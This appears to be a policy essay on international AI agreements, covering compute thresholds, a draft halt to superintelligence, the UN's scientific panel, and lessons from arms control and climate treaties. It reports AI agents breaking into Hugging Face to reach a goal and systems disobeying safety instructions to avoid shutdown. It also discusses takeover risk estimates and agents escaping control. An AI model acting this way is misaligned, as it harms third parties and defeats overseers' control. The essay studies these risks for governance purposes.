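Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warn against drawing this lesson. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they sign. They seldom spend years negotiating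 promises they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only show that the promises were easy to keep.

Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and punish a violation by raising their tariffs again for a time. To sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, they need to threaten only two periods of punishment. Even if they threaten to punish forever, the largest cut they can sustain is about 37%.

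Governments reached consensus on an environmental plan for the Mediterranean by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution kept rising. An AI agreement could have the same flaw. If no government intends to let a model launch nuclear weapons, all of them can promise not to and keep that promise without changing anything they do. The promise may still be worth having as insurance against a future leader who thinks differently, but it would not make today's models any safer. For any proposed agreement, it helps to ask what a particular company or ministry would have to stop doing the day after its government signed.

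Barrett adds that a penalty strong enough to deter countries from staying out will also deter members from cheating, because a member that cheats can do no more harm than a country that never joined. This argument assumes that every country can see what the others do. A secret training run would let a state benefit from the others' restraint and avoid the penalty, so the argument applies to AI only as far as inspectors can find such runs.

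### The candidate agreements

Most proposed international agreements on AI fall between a promise to report accidents and a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The table lists the main ones from most modest to most far-reaching.

| Agreement | Risk it would lower | Who would have to consent | What others must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Governments learn of an accident too late or mistake it for an attack | Leaders, and the agencies that hold the information | Whether a serious incident happened and its government reported it on time |
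| Common testing standards | Companies release models with dangerous abilities that a test could have found | Governments of countries with frontier companies, plus legislatures if tests are compulsory | Whether the company released the same model that it submitted for testing |
| Red lines | Only the uses or abilities on the list | Every state able to cross the line, including its armed forces | Whether anyone has crossed the line |
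| Compute threshold with conditions | A company trains a very capable model without adequate safeguards | The US president and Congress; China's leadership and security services | The size of training runs, the audits, and whether companies obey an order to pause |
| Halt to superintelligence | Humans lose control of a superintelligence, for as long as the halt lasts | The same people, and later nearly every state with many AI chips | Where the chips are, what they are doing, and what researchers are working on |

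An incident notification agreement would define what counts as a serious incident, name a contact in each government and set a deadline for reporting. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is a start. The leaders who appealed for control of frontier AI that month also want governments to report serious incidents to each other, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch.

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, draws on a survey and interviews with experts about what forms of cooperation states could manage soon. It found that incident reporting was one of the most feasible, along with training for officials and shared lists of risks, because none of these requires states to reveal sensitive technical details. Reporting cannot prevent the first accident, but it may help others contain it and avoid the next one. However, a government may not know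 what has happened inside a company, or may prefer to keep quiet about it.

Governments could set common testing standards by agreeing on which abilities to test for, how to test for them, and when to accept each other's results. The September appeal asks developers to let independent experts examine new models thoroughly before release.

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of recent treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), describes the limits of such tests. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. The review also cites an argument that a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A model that knows little biology is unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen, but a model that answers biology questions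 well is not necessarily dangerous. Shared tests would probably catch some bad releases. How many would depend on whether companies had to act on a failed test, which standards alone do not determine.

**Red lines** are bans on particular uses or abilities of AI models, such as helping to develop biological weapons or copying themselves to other computers without permission. A ban on a use is easier to explain to a legislature than a limit on training, and companies can continue with everything else. But governments have to agree on exactly where the line is and what happens when someone crosses it. Some lines are also hard to police. An inspector can test whether a model can copy itself, but can't easily tell whether an army has used one to plan an attack.

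The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank widely regarded as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, has proposed response levels instead of fixed red lines. Under such a scheme, governments could agree in advance on what to do as the danger rises. For example, a company might have to inform its government at a low level, and governments might have to meet and order a pause at a high one. The September appeal includes a related proposal for UN members to consider a global body that would call states together once models pass certain capability limits.

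Response levels suit a technology for which nobody knows exactly where serious danger begins. They might also be easier for China's security services to accept, because a modest response need not involve foreign inspectors. But a government could keep postponing the next level by arguing for months about how worrying a situation is. To prevent this, the levels would need triggers that both sides can observe, so someone would still have to draw a few fixed lines.

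Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute is also easier to monitor than ideas or data, because it requires large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow companies to train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the auditors and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

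People who favour such thresholds disagree widely about where to put them. The EU's AI Act applies extra rules above 10^25 FLOP, and the Biden administration required reports above 10^26. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed generally start lower, between 10^21 and 10^25. Any threshold would need regular revision because better methods let companies build the same model with less compute.

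Proposals also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Some require developers to show that a model is safe, while others expect governments to show that it is dangerous. Because current tests are so unreliable, this choice could decide most cases.

Unlike a ban, this treaty would let companies continue whenever the auditors are satisfied, which should make it more acceptable to industry. It would still be very hard to get countries to agree to it. The United States would have to let an international network halt an American company's work, and Kratsios has rejected far weaker arrangements. China would have to let auditors examine its best models. Each country's institute might audit its own companies, which would ease both objections, but then each country would have to trust the other's results.

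**A halt to superintelligence.** In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The ban would be strict, starting at a hundredth of Biden's reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about four times the limit to train its R1 model.

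To enforce this, the coalition would have to find most of the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace them through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an advanced chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster could not do much forbidden training. But it could pass the lower threshold in about a week, so inspectors would need other ways to detect runs of that size.

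The draft would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, better methods could gradually make a permitted training run dangerous. The ban may be the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because it is harder for a state to find out what researchers are working on than to count chips. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers for this.

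An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other countries would receive security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and might face sanctions if they didn't. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence. Such disruption is close to Barrett's penalty on outsiders, but much more dangerous if the outsider has nuclear weapons.

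Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft, humanity would lose useful technology, America would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and a system this powerful could help authoritarians. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and they think nobody is on course to learn how to control a superintelligence in time. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could reasonably reject the same draft. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

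### What to pursue first

People who want to reduce the risk disagree about where to start. Ebner and colleagues favour small steps, such as shared lists of risks and incident reports, which they think give governments a common language and build the trust required for stronger rules. Small steps are also worthwhile even if nothing follows. A government that learns within an hour that an AI agent has escaped can protect its hospitals, even if no one ever signs a treaty on training.

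The worry is that leaders will announce an incident channel, take credit for dealing with AI, and move on to another subject without agreeing to anything more. Delay is also a problem, since Scher and colleagues expect a halt to become harder to verify as chips spread, more countries learn to make them, and AI begins to speed up AI research. Compiling a register of large chip clusters would be tedious now and might be impossible in ten years.

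The two camps are a little closer than this suggests. Scher and colleagues present the full treaty as a destination and include a plan for reaching their halt in stages. Judged as progress toward that destination, some small steps are much better than others. A joint team that tests models or a chip register would be useful for any later agreement, but another declaration that AI should benefit humanity would not.

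AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects to making an international agreement the priority. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, responded to the September appeal by saying that politicians are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology. According to cash.ch, he said that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on undisturbed. He thinks the European Union and the American government should immediately enforce existing European rules and laws against computer attacks. He expects the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

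Governments often have more power than they use. An American company's agents carried out the summer break-ins, and American prosecutors can investigate that company without China's permission. A government that never enforces its own laws will have trouble convincing others that it would enforce a treaty.

Existing law would not be enough on its own. Laws against hacking punish people after an attack, and no fine would help after an irreversible loss of control. European rules can apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but not to a laboratory in China or America that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use. And a president who believes his country is in an AI race may not want to fine its leading company. Governments can enforce existing law while they negotiate a treaty, because prosecutors would bring the cases and diplomats would handle the negotiations.

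People also disagree about how much of a treaty its supporters should write in advance. Some argue that the text can wait until states share an aim. Governments began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing on what it should accomplish. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, others better surveillance or stronger health systems. The agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in 2025 leaves countries in charge of their own responses and postpones the difficult question of how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. The nuclear superpowers did share the aim of avoiding nuclear war. Over decades, they found many partial ways to pursue it, including limits on tests and missiles, without starting from a complete design.

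The nuclear case also shows that a shared aim may not be enough. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to rid the world of atomic weapons. The Americans wanted international control in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither trusted the other to follow through if it went first, and they reached no agreement. An AI halt could fail over the same question of order if, for example, Beijing wanted equal access to chips before it allowed inspections and Washington wanted inspections before it sold more chips.

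It seems sensible to leave exact thresholds open until governments want a deal, but to work out early how to check compliance and who has to move first. Engineers may need years to develop a chip whose past use can be verified, and political will can't speed this up much in an emergency. A published draft helps people find out what they disagree about. Two governments may both say they want "safe AI" and discover only when they read a draft that one of them means a ban.

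An ambitious goal that will probably fail can still be worth pursuing if success would achieve enough. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated the chance of an AI takeover in several scenarios that differ in how hard people try to prevent one. In Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each company work on implementing safety measures. In Plan A, a strong international agreement with real enforcement slows AI development. He first put the chance of a takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, but later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

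These figures are Greenblatt's own judgement, since there are no past AI takeovers to calculate from. Changing 7% to 19% nearly tripled the risk that remains after a successful treaty, and other informed people would start far below 45%. His estimates are still useful for seeing how the choice works.

Suppose a campaign for common testing standards has an 80% chance of success and would lower the chance of a takeover by 1 percentage point. A campaign for Plan A has only a 5% chance of success, but on Greenblatt's later figures it would lower the risk by 26 points. The expected reduction is 0.8 points for the testing standards and 1.3 for Plan A. Plan A is the better choice as long as its chance of success is above about 3%. However, all these numbers except the 26 points are invented, and nobody can distinguish a 3% chance of a treaty from a 5% chance.

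The two campaigns would also affect each other. If the campaign for Plan A led Chinese officials to see testing standards as the first stage of an American plan to inspect their laboratories, they could reject the standards too. But the tests could also raise the chance of Plan A well above 5% by giving both governments their first experience of checking each other's models.

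## Establishing a shared account of the danger

Governments have to see roughly the same danger before they will pursue any goal together. In September 2026, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. That same month, according to the Center on International Cooperation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. Governments also began far apart on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, but they came to share a view, partly because scientists had developed one first.

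### How experts change what governments want

Governments often don't know what their interests are when a technical problem is new. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that officials then turn to "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, a view of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a rough idea of what to do. These networks have the most influence while officials are still uncertain, and much less once ministries have settled on a position.

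In the same year, Emanuel Adler traced one such community, the Americans who invented modern arms control. In the 1950s, most people who worried about nuclear weapons wanted countries to give them up. A group of economists, physicists and strategists, including Thomas Schelling, instead wanted each superpower to be sure it could retaliate after any attack, so that neither would gain by striking first. This led them to the odd conclusion that missile defences could be dangerous. A country that could shield its cities might dare to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the shield.

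Adler and Haas described four steps by which such an idea becomes an official position. Experts develop it, then spread it to colleagues and officials. Politicians choose it over rival ideas because it suits their purposes, and it lasts if agencies, laws or treaties come to depend on it. The first three steps went quickly in Washington because President Kennedy brought several of the arms controllers into his administration in 1961, but in Moscow the process had to start from the beginning.

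The Soviet Union came to see missile defences as a danger partly through Pugwash, a series of conferences named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reacted angrily when the US defense secretary made the same argument to him in 1967. But the scientists kept meeting, and some of the Soviet ones had access to their country's leaders. In 1968 Moscow agreed to talks that would cover defences. Four years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

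The scientists deserve only part of the credit. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, the US Senate came within one vote of stopping the American system in 1969, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that American engineers would win a race to improve them. Both governments might have wanted a limit anyway, but years before the negotiators needed one, the scientists had given them a reason for a limit that made sense to both sides.

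AI scientists from different countries also meet to agree on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) came out of the second such meeting, in May 2026. Agreeing on what to study is useful, but it won't change what a government wants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examines 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. One of them concludes that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability". The nuclear powers reached a shared understanding of nuclear stability only once each could destroy the other.

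The nearest candidate for AI is probably "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal Hatz also describes, in which each power refrains from seeking dominance through superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Like the argument against nuclear missile defences, it gives a country in the lead a reason to think its lead makes it less safe. Strategists in Beijing would also have to find it convincing.

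### Why ozone moved governments faster than climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. For a decade governments argued from separate national studies with different estimates of the damage. In 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists, which gave delegates a shared set of figures to use when debating what to do.

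The science was incomplete when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. British researchers had reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica two years earlier, but nobody had proved what caused it. In those same weeks, researchers were flying from Chile into the ozone hole, where they found that ozone was low in places with a lot of reactive chlorine. Governments had this evidence when they tightened the treaty in 1990.

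In 1988 governments set up a much larger apparatus for climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the published research every five to seven years. Government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line, so a few determined countries can hold up a sentence for hours. This process makes the reports slow and cautious, but it also makes it awkward for a minister to dismiss a conclusion that her own delegation approved.

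The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped start the talks that led to the UN climate convention two years later. The IPCC's 2021 report called human influence on the climate unequivocal. Yet the world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year than it did in 1990.

Cost explains most of the difference between the responses to ozone depletion and climate change. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. Once American officials believed the science, they had a selfish reason to act. Cutting carbon dioxide means changing how nearly everyone produces energy, and many of the benefits go to other countries or to people not yet born. Governments therefore had less selfish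 reason to act on climate change, even after the IPCC persuaded them that the problem was real.

| | Ozone | Climate | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What scientists can show | How CFCs destroy ozone, with measurements from the atmosphere | That humans are warming the planet, but not exactly where the worst dangers begin | That some AI agents pursue goals nobody gave them, but not how far this could go |
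| Who has to change | A small number of chemical companies | Nearly everyone who uses energy | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| What could replace the dangerous thing | Other chemicals, within years | Cleaner energy, over decades | Existing or more specialised models, which do less |
| How governments take part in the assessment | They receive the scientists' findings | They approve the summary line by line | They nominate advisers or appoint the experts |

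As in the ozone case, AI has few producers, but a government that limits frontier models gives up much more than a type of spray can. The evidence of danger is also weaker than in either older case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors verified compliance with a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They told the two apart by measuring neutrons, and any trained expert could check the result. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model will cause harm, and researchers who study the inside of models haven't yet produced evidence that the whole field accepts.

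Even a strong consensus among AI scientists would probably move governments first towards less demanding measures, such as incident reports. Leaders would accept a limit on training only if they believed it left their own country better off, and scientists can supply only part of that argument.

### A danger that nobody can locate

Scientists can say that a course is dangerous without knowing where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this uncertainty matters. Their players stood in for countries, and each decided how much to spend on cutting emissions. If a group did too little to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold, everyone in it suffered a large loss.

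When the players knew where the threshold was, groups nearly always avoided the loss. Not knowing how large the loss would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. In experiments of this kind, groups that know the threshold pledge about as much as they proposed and contribute about as much as they pledged, while groups that don't know it pledge less than they proposed and contribute even less.

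In a simple example with invented numbers, ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 1 per unit. If their combined cuts are large enough, they avoid a disaster that would cost each country 20.

| Total cut needed | What a country saves itself by making one more unit of cuts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 20, if its unit is the one that reaches 50 | Each cuts 5, and they are safe |
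| Somewhere from 41 to 50, all equally likely | 2, once the total has reached 40 | Each cuts 5, and they are safe |
| Somewhere from 1 to 100, all equally likely | 0.2 | Nobody cuts, and disaster follows |

In the first case, a country that skips a single unit saves 1 and loses 20, so it will do its share as long as it trusts the others to do theirs. In the last case, each unit cut lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 2 to the ten countries together but only 0.2 to the country that gives up 1 to make the cut. All ten would be better off if each cut 10 units and removed the risk, but no country has a self-interested reason to cut any.

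The middle case matters most for scientists, because the countries cooperate there without knowing the exact threshold. With these numbers, they have a reason to keep their promises whenever the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 20 units. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a similar dividing line, with groups succeeding when uncertainty is small and failing when it is large. In their laboratory experiments, behaviour changed sharply around that line. Barrett doubts that reducing uncertainty can save the climate talks. According to Climate Central, he thinks uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero, which he considers impossible.

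For AI the range is very wide. Some researchers think that one of the next few generations of models could escape human control, and others think that nothing built with current methods ever will. If governments behave like the players in the experiments, narrowing down when a loss of control could happen will achieve more than convincing them that it would be terrible. This applies only to leaders who already accept the danger, because the players had all been told that the threshold existed. A president who thinks the warnings are a hoax is more like a player who hasn't been told. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so even a vague warning helps a little.

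The players' contributions were also added together, whereas loss of control may be a weakest-link problem, in which one developer's failure is enough to cause it. But a government that doubts its rivals still has to consider that its own next training run could go wrong.

Governments can partly make up for the lack of a known danger threshold by setting an artificial one. The limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty doesn't mark the point at which models become dangerous, but each side can tell whether the other has crossed it and respond. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that when a natural threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because a country that cheats brings the disaster on itself. Governments have to enforce an artificial limit themselves.

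Scientists should be careful not to present a danger threshold they have made up as a scientific finding. If they announced a precise threshold to help diplomats, and companies passed it without harm, governments would have good reason to distrust the next warning.

### Two scientific bodies for AI

The older of the two main assessments began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where governments asked for a regular review of the science. Over 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The experts had full control over the text. Their chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known people to warn about losing control of AI.

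The UN's body took longer to set up. In September 2024 a group of experts advising the UN asked for a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed the 40 members Guterres had recommended. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the UN record, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Bengio now co-chairs this panel too, alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

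Its members published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after their appointment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that in laboratory tests some systems have disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. The report also covers farming, education and child safety, and this breadth probably helps explain the panel's support among poorer countries.

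The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covers a much narrower subject, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present that summer.

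Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation of why a misaligned goal is worse than an ordinary error. Making a model more capable helps if it gives wrong answers because it knows too little, but if it is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, it becomes better at pursuing that goal.

The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. After the threshold experiments, this looks like a serious omission, but it was an honest one because any figure would have been a guess. The three conditions may also be more useful to negotiators than a figure, because inspectors can check whether a company lets its agents reach the internet during a test but can't measure how close a model is to escaping control.

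### Objections to the AI panels

The United States objects that the UN panel is political. Lauren Lovelace, a US diplomat, told the General Assembly that her country would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she complained about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN chose the panel's members (AP, 2026). Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member.

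Guterres answers that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Two are American and two Chinese, and all 40 serve as individuals. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list. None of this shows why these 40 were better than the other candidates, so the complaint about transparency is reasonable. The fear of authoritarian influence looks weaker, judging by what the panel has published. A brief about agents escaping from their developers embarrasses an American company, but it is hard to read as propaganda for Beijing or Moscow.

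It is also awkward that Bengio leads both assessments, because a sceptic can dismiss them together as the work of one worried man. His colleagues can reply that many experts with different opinions share the writing. The panel's report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. But agreement between the two assessments would be more convincing if they had separate leaders.

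In late November, a dispute over sponsorship made things worse. A UN committee passed a Russian resolution dealing partly with support for the panel by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The vote shows how easily states can end up fighting over a scientific body, but it doesn't mean that 57 states reject the science. Several countries that voted no had welcomed the panel in February, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

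Slowness is less of a problem for the panel than for the IPCC. The panel will report every year and publish briefs in between, and its brief on Hugging Face appeared about ten weeks after the attack. Even so, its members cite a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which would make those tasks three to eight times longer from one annual report to the next. Working fast also has a drawback, since the panel released its September brief unedited and expects to revise it.

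Dependence on companies for evidence is a more serious weakness. Scientists didn't need a company's permission to fly an aircraft through the ozone hole. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the members drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR (an American organisation that tests AI models) and wider research for the September brief. Having two companies involved helps, because Hugging Face has no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, whose agents attacked it. But if OpenAI's agents had broken out and damaged nobody else's systems, the panel could have learned of it only if OpenAI had chosen to tell someone. Only governments can fix this, by requiring companies to keep records of such incidents and hand them over.

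*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects to the account itself. It argues that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules poorly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. The paper accuses the panel of treating the agents' written messages as evidence of humanlike motives, and of shifting blame from the company to the model. Its authors would rather rely on corporate liability law, which doesn't require settling whether AI could wipe out humanity.

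The panel had already conceded part of this. Its members say that the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that words such as "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour. They also accept that liability can make companies more careful, but they think courts would struggle to decide what caused an AI accident and how a single firm could pay for a very large one. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be negligent in testing a system that is also pursuing a goal nobody assigned to it.

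The dispute matters for diplomacy because it affects whether governments need a treaty. American courts can deal with corporate misconduct without one, but if current training methods tend to produce such goals, a laboratory in any country could have the same accident, which gives governments a reason to agree on precautions.

### When an assessment becomes a way to wait

In 1980 the US Congress created a ten-year research programme on acid rain, which was damaging lakes and forests in both the United States and Canada. The programme cost roughly half a billion dollars and produced good research, but it served mostly as a reason to wait. For most of the decade the Reagan administration answered Canadian complaints by saying that more research had to come first. When Congress passed strict emissions limits in 1990, it made little use of the programme's final report.

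The following signs suggest that negotiators are actually using an assessment:

- They ask the scientists a specific question and set a date for the answer. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, governments requested a report on warming of 1.5°C, and they received it in 2018.
- They write the scientists' measurements into the agreement. The Montreal Protocol counts each chemical according to how much ozone it destroys.
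- They give the scientists access to information that companies or ministries would prefer to keep.
- A government accepts a finding that weakens its own bargaining position.

It is a bad sign when governments praise a report without tying any decision to it and then commission another, or when the only officials who cite it already agreed with it. Open hostility is harder to interpret. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate talks "welcome" the report on 1.5°C of warming. They may have objected because they expected the report to have consequences.

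The September brief on AI at least reached people with power. The panel published it two days before the Security Council discussed frontier AI, and Bengio attended the meeting. Guterres supported the findings and called for a new international body to set standards, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*. The panel itself had made no recommendations, but his call probably strengthened American suspicion that UN science is the first step towards UN regulation. At the Council, Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

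The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on that week is a better test than the speeches of whether their governments share the panel's account of the danger, because officials on both sides will have to decide which incidents to report. If they include an agent that gets around its restrictions but harms nobody, they will have accepted much of that account, whether or not they mention the UN. But if they report only attacks that cause damage, each government will hear about the other's accidents only after the harm is done.

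## Winning over voters and companies

Even if scientists convince a president that AI is dangerous, he still has to consider voters, and companies that can spend heavily against him. Either group can widen or narrow the country's win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s shows how far voters can push a reluctant government.

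### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft meant mainly to carry them. A complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit on numbers, because any new missile would be a violation. Voters could also understand it without learning the details of arms control.

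The campaigners began locally. In November 1980, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts backed the nuclear freeze, although many of the towns also voted for Ronald Reagan. About 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982, and in June up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. National polls found about 70% of Americans in favour.

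Congress was less enthusiastic. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982. It passed one in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after adding a provision that the freeze could lapse if reductions didn't follow. Three weeks later it voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. Reagan had endorsed a rival resolution that called for a freeze after deep cuts to equal levels, which let senators say they supported "a freeze" without stopping any weapons programs. Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1984, supported the freeze and lost 49 states.

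The superpowers never froze their arsenals, but historians disagree about whether the campaign changed Reagan's policy in other ways. Lawrence Wittner argues that it did, since Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in 1982 and softened his language as the protests grew. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, later said the White House had taken the movement seriously as a threat to funding for new weapons. Paul Lettow thinks Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons long predated the campaign. Beth Fischer attributes his change of tone largely to a fear of accidental war that grew in late 1983. The 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles came after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power and the campaign had faded.

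The campaign probably brought Reagan to the negotiating table sooner, but it had much less influence on what he would accept. Voters can easily see whether a president is holding talks, but it is harder for them to judge whether the other side could accept the terms he proposes.

### What makes voters accept a costly agreement

Support for the freeze fell sharply when pollsters described a version that would let the Soviets cheat or leave them ahead. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) measured how much such terms affect support for climate treaties. In 2012 the polling company YouGov showed 8,500 adults in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary agreements and asked which they preferred. The researchers set each agreement's terms at random to work out how much each term changed the answers.

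The table gives average effects across the four countries, taken from an earlier version of the study, Bechtel and Scheve's *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012).

| Change in the agreement | Effect on the chance that a person chooses it |
|---|---|
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 1% of GDP (at 1%, $107 a month for an American household) | 10 points lower |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | 9 points higher |
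| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | 15 points higher |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | 5 to 7 points higher |
| A medium penalty for missing targets, instead of none | 2 points lower |
| A high penalty, instead of none | 5 points lower |

If these effects simply add up, people would prefer, by about 5 points, an agreement among 160 countries that costs 1% of GDP to one among 20 countries that costs half as much. Broad participation can therefore make up for some extra cost.

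One reason is fairness. Before the main questions, respondents played a game in which they could give part of a gift card to a stranger. Those who gave more when the stranger gave more were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries taking part. Another reason is that people expect a larger agreement to work better. Raising participation from 20 countries to 160 added 20 points among those who already favoured climate cooperation, but only 9 among the rest.

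A small penalty for missing targets made a climate agreement more popular in France and Germany but not in Britain or the United States. People in all four countries preferred monitoring by an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves, but sceptics of climate cooperation liked an agreement less if the United Nations did the monitoring. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013) reports that the best design changes turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in Britain, France and Germany, but raised support in the United States only from 29% to 47%.

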